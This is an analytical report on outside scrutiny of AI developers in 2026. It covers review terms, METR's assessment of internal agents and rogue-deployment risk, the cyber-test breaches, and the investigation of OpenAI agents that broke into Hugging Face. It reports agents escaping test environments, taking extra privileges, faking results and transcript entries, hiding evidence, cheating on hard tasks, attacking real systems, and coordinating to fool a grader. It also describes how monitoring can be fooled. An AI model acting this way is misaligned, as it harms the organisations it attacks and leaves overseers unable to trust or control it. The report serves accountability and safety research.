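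Anthropic's rules on independence are stricter than the terms OpenAI has published. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also may not be close relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers that "depend entirely" on continued work with AI developers for their income and standing. That wording still allows a firm that gets most of its income from AI developers.

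The timetable is a weakness because a serious objection could become public five weeks after executives have made their decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment and any plans to deploy the model, then send the report to the board and the Trust. The outside reviewers get it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

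The policy also provides for a third party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures. This is closer to an audit, but it covers only procedure, so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had published every report on time even if the reasoning in them was poor.

### What a reviewer can learn from a selected file

A reviewer of this kind sees mostly what the developer chose to collect and hand over. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the August 2026 report, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

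A good reviewer can reduce this problem by telling readers what is missing, and METR mostly does so in its published reviews. METR examined all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR accepted that publishing the passages would disadvantage Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but thought that some information from one of them could have been published with little harm. In the pilot, METR persuaded Anthropic to explain publicly what kind of information one important redaction covered.

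METR also published some unflattering facts that Anthropic had told it only in private. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 did worryingly well on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the result but made it slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. METR also disclosed that an automated search for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, which Anthropic then gave a basic check by hand.

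But METR checked only whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. It did not assess whether the report should have included the many other things METR learned in private. A developer that wants to keep something quiet could leave it out of the draft, and there would be no redaction to examine.

The developers also had some control over the reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review of the Opus 4.6 report but did not. METR disclosed this power and hopes to remove it from later agreements. METR did reword one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. Under Anthropic's current policy, reviewers in the formal process must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like. OpenAI intervened more directly over gpt-oss, asking METR to remove a mention of differences between the draft and final papers from its discussion of the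 missing thresholds, because drafts are confidential. METR disclosed the deletion, so readers know that the two versions differed but not how. METR later assessed four companies under terms that gave them no right to approve its industry-level report.

Checking what a developer says is harder than listing what it withholds. In the pilot, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These checks might expose a careless answer, but a company determined to mislead METR could probably have passed them.

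Some problems are missing from a developer's risk argument because the developer hasn't noticed them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that it had run 133 million contractor chats over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, says that Anthropic had previously missed this gap and revised its earlier risk rating as a result. A reviewer could have studied Anthropic's description of its filters closely and found nothing wrong. To discover the gap, she would have needed to send test requests through the contractors' accounts or compare the filters' logs with a list of every way people accessed the models.

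## METR's 2026 assessment of four developers

Most of the tests and reviews so far examined a single model before its public launch. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published on May 19, 2026, instead covered models that developers use internally, some of which may never go on sale. It assessed the AI agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision) used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026.

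The previous autumn, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) proposed assessing each company as a whole, at regular intervals, and combining the results into a public account of the risk that the industry loses control of its AI. A model's abilities and inclinations explain only part of that risk. The same model could do far more damage at a company that lets it start jobs unwatched than at one that checks everything it does, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal that difference.

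### From access to publication

The four companies signed pilot agreements with METR, whose law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped negotiate them. Each company gave METR access to the most capable model or models it was using internally, with their unedited chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.

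METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft, stating that this was a notice and not a request for approval. After they commented, it made minor edits to correct details or add information.

The companies could therefore decide which of their own facts were released, but they had no right to approve the report. If METR had learned that one company's monitors missed a tenth of what its agents did, the company could have kept that figure out of the report. METR could presumably still have taken it into account when judging the risk, so readers would have had METR's judgement without part of the evidence for it. Under OpenAI's "Supplier" wording, the company could have blocked the judgement as well.

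METR had less freedom in at least one later review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October 2026 under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change. They expected different terms in future.

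### Could agents run without permission?

METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to make a program faster. The agent, short of computing power, starts a second copy of itself on the company's machines, and the copy keeps running when the engineer thinks the job is over.

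METR's *Progress Report* (2026) groups six key facts under the headings means, motive and opportunity. The table is based on the report's summary of its findings.

| | What made a rogue deployment plausible | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harmful actions could agents take? | Agents completed software projects that take human experts days or weeks, where progress was cheap to check | They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
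| Motive: might they attempt such actions? | On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to finish | Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious action to gain long-term power |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Monitoring systems varied in quality, and it was possible to disable or fool them | Models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work; monitors also caught many real cases |

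The evidence on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. One benchmark, MirrorCode, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could do this for programs that would take a person weeks. They can work on such a task by trial and error, but an agent hiding from its own company can't, because its first mistake may expose it.

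Agents did badly on other work that needs judgement. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in four attempts.

Both the agents' skill and their permissions mattered. According to the law firm Akerman, METR did not see any of the four companies impose strict limits on all agents' permissions or require a person to review their work. An agent that works through an employee's account can usually do whatever that employee can, but one company gave its agents separate logins with tailored limits.

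On motive, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra privileges, made up results and tried to hide what they had done. METR took some incidents from system cards and others from its own tests, and the companies told it about more privately. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an incident in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and then inserted code to erase the evidence.

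The count of 44 incidents is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents did in the same period. It would also be a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that watches its agents closely and tells METR what it finds will add more incidents to the list than one that does neither.

Most of this misconduct had a mundane purpose, such as getting a good score on a task. 80,000 Hours describes a task in which Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Opus noticed that the scoring program would check only the answers, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent that takes extra computing power for the same reason has taken a step towards a rogue deployment, even if its only aim is a good score. Cheating became much more common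 when tasks were hard. Once METR had made one programming task difficult enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

METR gave little weight to benchmarks of misbehaviour or to staged demonstrations, which is sensible because models often recognise when they are being tested. As a result, its more reassuring finding, that it knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power, depends heavily on what the companies had noticed and chosen to report.

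As part of the evidence on opportunity, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. He could disable or fool it with modest effort, but METR thinks current models would find this very hard.

METR's confidence in monitoring rested mostly on the design of each company's best model, which prevented long chains of reasoning unless the model wrote them down. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Those statements do not rule out training that had this effect unintentionally, and Anthropic had already revised its first answer to METR about training pressure during the 2025 pilot review. The basis for METR's confidence may also be weakening, given what GPT-6 Astra could later do without written reasoning.

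METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The reassuring half of that conclusion assumes that the company has already noticed something wrong and is investigating. The Decoder reports that in July OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Those models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after METR's assessment, so the delay doesn't prove METR wrong about the earlier ones. But it suggests that how quickly a company notices trouble deserves as much attention as its ability to stop it.

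### What the companies could keep out

In a footnote to the executive summary, METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and gives four reasons to read the report with care.

First, a company could withdraw without anyone outside finding out, until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before that step, so a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of the company's agents and then withdrawn.

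The four named companies stayed, but the terms make it impossible to know whether a fifth began and left. If the company with the worst monitoring had done so, the report could describe the other four accurately and still make the industry look safer than it was. Some of METR's own staff might not have known. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) assigns confidentiality levels to relationships with developers, among other things, and the strictest level keeps information from most colleagues.

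There is a case for letting companies withdraw silently. Nobody had done such an exercise before, and a company's lawyers could not have known what METR would find. If withdrawals had been public, some companies might well have refused to take part rather than risk a headline about pulling out. For a first attempt, having four companies on weak terms was probably more useful than having one or two on strong terms. That argument gets weaker each time the exercise is repeated, because the companies now know what taking part involves.

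Second, METR did not mark every redaction. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

If the missing details supported claims that remain in the report, removing them made the argument harder to check but not necessarily wrong. Still, METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report had discussed every redaction. A full list would have been longer for four companies and much more confidential material, but METR could at least have published the number of redactions for each company.

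METR also left out some unflattering claims that it judged "neither solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. Cutting weak and irrelevant claims is reasonable, but METR mentions doing so only for unflattering ones. If it kept flattering claims of the same quality, the report would lean towards the companies.

Finally, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. Its conclusion covers agents at all four, so a reader can't tell whether one company is much worse than the others. The separate logins, for example, seem to be a useful precaution, but Akerman's account doesn't identify the company that used them, so the other three don't have to explain why they didn't.

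80,000 Hours compared individual companies, which METR avoided. It says that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to a model's weights, that Google DeepMind planned such a rule but might not have had it yet, and that Meta was not known to have one. This comparison is much more useful to a customer or a regulator than a statement about the whole industry, but it is also what a company would fear from joining an assessment with its rivals. METR compared the companies less than the Future of Life Institute, which grades them against each other, even though METR had much better evidence.

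### What METR stood to lose

METR's *Featured Research* lists the Frontier Risk Report among the work for which METR accepts no compensation. Most of METR's income comes from donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder had earlier been open to such donations, within limits. In a fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she listed them among METR's possible conflicts of interest and wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

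METR is also well funded. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That would pay for more than a hundred basic audits at $600,000 each, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

Even with donated funding, however, METR relies on the companies for access to unreleased models. METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with them, and that this affected both the design of the pilot, such as the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. Although the companies were not paying METR, one that was unhappy with the report could have declined to take part in the next one or stopped giving METR early access to its models.

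Access probably helps METR to raise money too. Its 2026 progress report, written for supporters, presents the "unprecedented access" behind the Frontier Risk Report as an achievement. If two of the four companies had refused access, METR would have had less to show its donors. It therefore still has a conflict of interest, though a weaker one than a firm that depends on developers' fees, whose incentives a later section examines.

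Recruitment also ties METR to the companies it assesses. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the AI companies, because it needs staff who understand how those companies train and safeguard their models. Their background makes them better at spotting weak arguments, but it may also give them friends and possible future employers at those companies. METR doesn't list this among the pressures on the pilot.

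Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research similarly acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their later report about the Hugging Face attack.

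A reader commenting below METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report argued that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is a fair description of the pilot, though the balance can change. A company that publicly refuses a well-known assessor faces pressure to explain why, particularly if its rivals have agreed. By allowing a silent exit, METR removed that pressure and gave up much of its leverage to get the companies to take part.

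By October 2026 Anthropic had given METR staff much the same access to its systems as employees have, and had accepted that it could not veto their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR's patience and the careful tone of its spring report may have helped, but it is impossible to tell, since Anthropic by then had other reasons to want outside evaluators.

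### Responses and changes

The only documented fixes were at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours reports that the company was patching weaknesses as Rein found them, and fixed one in its monitoring within a day. Because that fix followed his finding so quickly, he probably prompted it. But a member of Anthropic's staff had started Rein's project separately from the four-company assessment, so the fixes are weak evidence for the effect of the assessment itself.

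There seems to be no public record of Google, Meta or OpenAI changing its permissions, monitoring or plans for a model because of METR's work. None of the four developers seems to have published a detailed reply to the findings. Their documented response to the draft consisted of comments that led METR to make minor edits.

The companies may have changed more in private. METR gave each one its own report, with details that the public version left out, and a security team would have good reason not to announce which gaps it had just closed. But a company that read its report and did nothing would also have announced nothing. METR could have reduced this uncertainty by publishing its recommendations to each company and later checking which ones the company adopted, as it did for OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment.

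METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would offer a chance to check. In the spring, none of the four developers strictly limited what all its agents could do. If one has done so by the next assessment, METR could ask when and why it made the change, and could publish the answer if the company allows it.

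## Breaches during 2026 cyber tests and the Hugging Face investigation

By the end of July 2026, models from all four developers in METR's spring assessment had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Outside assessors ran most of these tests. The tested versions lacked the usual safeguards, so a gap in the test environment could let them attack anyone on the internet.

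In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI then asked outsiders to investigate how the agents had behaved.

### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when it tested o3, builds simulated computer networks for capture-the-flag tests. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular raised $80 million at a $450 million valuation in September 2025 and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

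The fullest account of what went wrong is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines in Irregular's environment did have access, owing to what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. When Claude came across real systems, it usually took them for part of the exercise. Six runs led to breaches:

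- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name Irregular had given its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
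- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini each also attacked a real website because its domain matched the name of a fictional target. The three accounts are similar enough that the developers may have used the same flawed scenario, but none of them has named the affected company.

| Whose models | Who ran the test | When the breach happened | Who noticed |
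|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | From April | Anthropic, on July 23 and 24, while reviewing old transcripts |
| Google | Irregular | May | Irregular told Google in late July |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Before July 29 | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 |
| Meta | Irregular | Before the end of July | Irregular told Meta in late July |
| OpenAI and another developer | UK AI Security Institute | July 25 to 28 | The institute's security monitoring, on July 28 |
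| OpenAI | OpenAI | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20 |

The earliest of Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for about three months, and Google's for about two. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found all three of its breaches by July 24 and notified Irregular on July 27. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, so Anthropic's search probably led to the discovery of the other developers' breaches. Routine monitoring at Irregular and Anthropic had caught none of them. Two of the three organisations that Claude attacked had not noticed the attacks, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

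It is hard to say how much of the blame is Irregular's. The developers point to a misconfiguration in its environment. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that no model had carried out a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Anthropic accepted that either company could have prevented the breaches by checking every route to the internet before the tests or watching the logs during them. There seems to be no public account of which setting was wrong or whose job it was to check it.

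The entry conditions for assessors also had a gap. The "security readiness" that the Frontier Model Forum's members look for helps prevent outsiders from accessing the model, but it does little to stop the model from reaching outside systems.

### Operational failure or bad behaviour

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models believed what the prompt told them. That belief explains how Claude got onto real systems, but not everything it did there. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, and it kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken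 in.

Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents are weak evidence for a trend. It planned to give METR all the transcripts and some access to the models for an independent review. A month later, the review was still in preparation.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents on July 30 and OpenAI on August 4, and Meta's were public by August 7, but Google said nothing about its breaches until The Wall Street Journal reported them in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had until then been one of the few AI companies that had not disclosed a security lapse. An earlier hint came from ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, which pointed out that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer.

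Google argued that Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google didn't count the breaches as misalignment and thought they didn't warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. Google did inform the three companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google believed its safety checks had worked as intended. But the environment had failed to contain the model, and the damage was limited only because the model stopped.

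Irregular knew about the Google breaches about seven weeks before the public did. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed them on September 18, after the Journal's story. Irregular's contract with Google isn't public, so it's unclear whether the firm could have disclosed them earlier. It also had little reason to, since the story concerned both its client's model and its own mistake, and an assessor in that position is a poor source of public warnings.

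### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. The agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how they could use the open internet.

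The institute counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. OpenAI (2026) wrote in an August 4 post that GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of them and that models from another developer, which it did not name, caused the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view, opened accounts with outside services and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system connected to that server.

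The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. It detected the problem much faster than the breaches in Irregular's environment, which took months to discover, although a test that uses the live internet also needs closer monitoring. The institute told OpenAI on August 3, six days after detecting the activity.

AISI thinks the missing instruction may have contributed. This fits its later simulations with Astra, in which attacks on outside targets nearly disappeared when the instructions ruled out using the internet. But clear instructions help only if they are accurate. Anthropic's prompt wrongly said there was no internet access, which led Claude to treat real companies as simulated ones.

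### Precautions after the breaches

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Its August 31 update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also mentions stronger security protocols and organisational changes. Anthropic promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its contractors. By mid-September it had disclosed a fourth incident.

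Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began a white paper on containing models during evaluations. Google worked with Irregular to change the testing process. OpenAI said it would review its process for approving internet access and reduced safeguards in outside tests, along with its expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test. Most of these changes were still plans when the companies announced them, and readers can't yet check how strict the resulting rules are.

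While outside tests are suspended, a developer has only its own measurements of what a new model can do in an attack. If stricter isolation rules make outside testing slow or expensive, smaller assessors may drop out. The field would then depend even more on a few firms like Irregular, when one firm's mistake has already affected four developers.

### Hugging Face and the missed warnings

The breach by OpenAI's agents began during testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for several days, and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. Between July 11 and 13, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

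OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes several earlier chances to notice the danger. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. OpenAI repaired the store and restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

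Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved only after another internal alert on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as describing warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

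### Three investigators, six days

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, with Greenblatt working under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could see and what OpenAI excluded.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample overrepresented agents that attacked. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their first two private reports. OpenAI invited them back each time, and their criticism changed what it let them see. For the third visit, it added 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from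 agents that had used the main message board during the incident. The final set held about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files.

They also tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. The results suggested that the agents in their set had posted well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts still lacked small parts, and a few agents had communicated elsewhere.

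The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had cut off access to that model after the incident, even for its own researchers.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had proposed in a general plan for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern.

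These exclusions removed the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI's managers. Someone who read only the outside report would not learn that staff had let the June test continue. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted more access for investigations of this kind, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the narrow terms. The commenter called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and for laws to compel it if companies refuse.

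### AI agents as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents were also sometimes too lenient. An agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second then suggested that the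 first had overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved of the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. A different company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, though it might have made just as many ordinary errors. To use one, OpenAI would have had to let sensitive transcripts leave its systems or bring a rival's model inside.

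Mother Jones cited the short visits and the use of AI agents as reasons to doubt that the study was complete. The criticism is fair for the report's individual stories, which depend on what the agents highlighted. It matters less for the basic scale of the attack, which the investigators could check against the message records. The investigators also had no practical alternative to using agents, because three people could have read only a tiny sample of the records in six days.

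### Payment and editing

METR took no fee. OpenAI supplied free credits for using its model, which the investigators estimated were worth about $400,000, and raised the processing limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. The value of the credits alone falls within Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of a complete AAL-1 audit. The credits covered a cost of the investigation and were not profit for METR, but without them the investigators could have read far less.

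OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased other passages. OpenAI also withheld some figures and details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

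OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators corrected it and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. By contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change the tone of METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell what the earlier draft's tone was.

### Where the two reports differ

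The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI says the investigators' work informed its analysis. The table compares the two accounts.

| Question | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked | To find or steal solutions to their tasks |
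| Did they falsify records? | About 7% of transcripts contained faked entries, all small tests | Agents tried, but no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Only rarely | Little evidence of it |
| How did impossible tasks contribute? | They drove agents to cheat; ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40% | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them |
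| How did the behaviour arise? | Outside the agreed scope | Cheating and probing of systems increased during training |

The outsiders explain the agents' motive better than OpenAI does. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, so most had no need to steal one. The paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its answer improperly. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face, largely to get past this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not used such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. Some agents also wanted solutions to particular tasks, so OpenAI's explanation is incomplete rather than wrong.

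The difference affects the remedy. A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by making the answers inaccessible. But if agents are trying to fool whoever checks their work, they may also interfere with monitoring, and hiding the answers won't prevent that.

The disagreement over records is harder to settle. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could appear to run one command while running another, and that this had put false entries into transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives an example in which the recorded output plainly doesn't match the recorded command. OpenAI says that its graders and monitors were unaffected. It may mean a different set of logs, but it doesn't explain how the two findings fit together, which matters to anyone who will rely on transcripts to investigate the next incident.

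Only OpenAI's evidence on training is public. OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the instructions and tools it uses in its commercial products can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. Outsiders have not verified either figure. CrowdStrike, a security company working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, helped validate key findings about the incident, which is different from publishing an independent assessment.

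### What followed from the breach, and what from the investigation

OpenAI took most of its emergency measures before the outside investigators' first visit, which began on July 29. It started shutting down ExploitGym on July 19, had blocked the test completely by the next day, and stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25.

It is less clear from the timing whether the investigators influenced later decisions. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. By then it had received at least two versions of the investigators' report, which could have influenced the decision, but no one seems to have said so publicly. OpenAI's plan of action includes wider monitoring of agents' reasoning, round-the-clock alerts and training to make agents more resistant to messages from unverified channels. This last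 measure fits the investigators' findings about the message board particularly well, but OpenAI doesn't credit the investigators with any specific measure and had studied the same behaviour itself.

Officials seem to have responded to the breach rather than to the investigation. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, which Axios described as a probe of the breach. Axios also reported that the Federal Trade Commission's wider investigation of AI companies began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Neither that disclosure nor the METR report could therefore have prompted it.

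California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also accused OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. He doesn't mention the investigation in the quoted remarks. The outside report could not have supplied the count of 80 or much evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because its terms excluded the wider pattern and the company's conduct. OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed looks more useful to a prosecutor.

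The investigation had a clearer effect on later access arrangements. In September, OpenAI pledged to let evaluators work inside the company, and in November it announced agreements with four of them, including METR. It cited the Hugging Face investigation as part of its experience with outside assessors and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

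## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that urged AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed the same day, saying OpenAI would host them too, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

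The companies also promised freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports, and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

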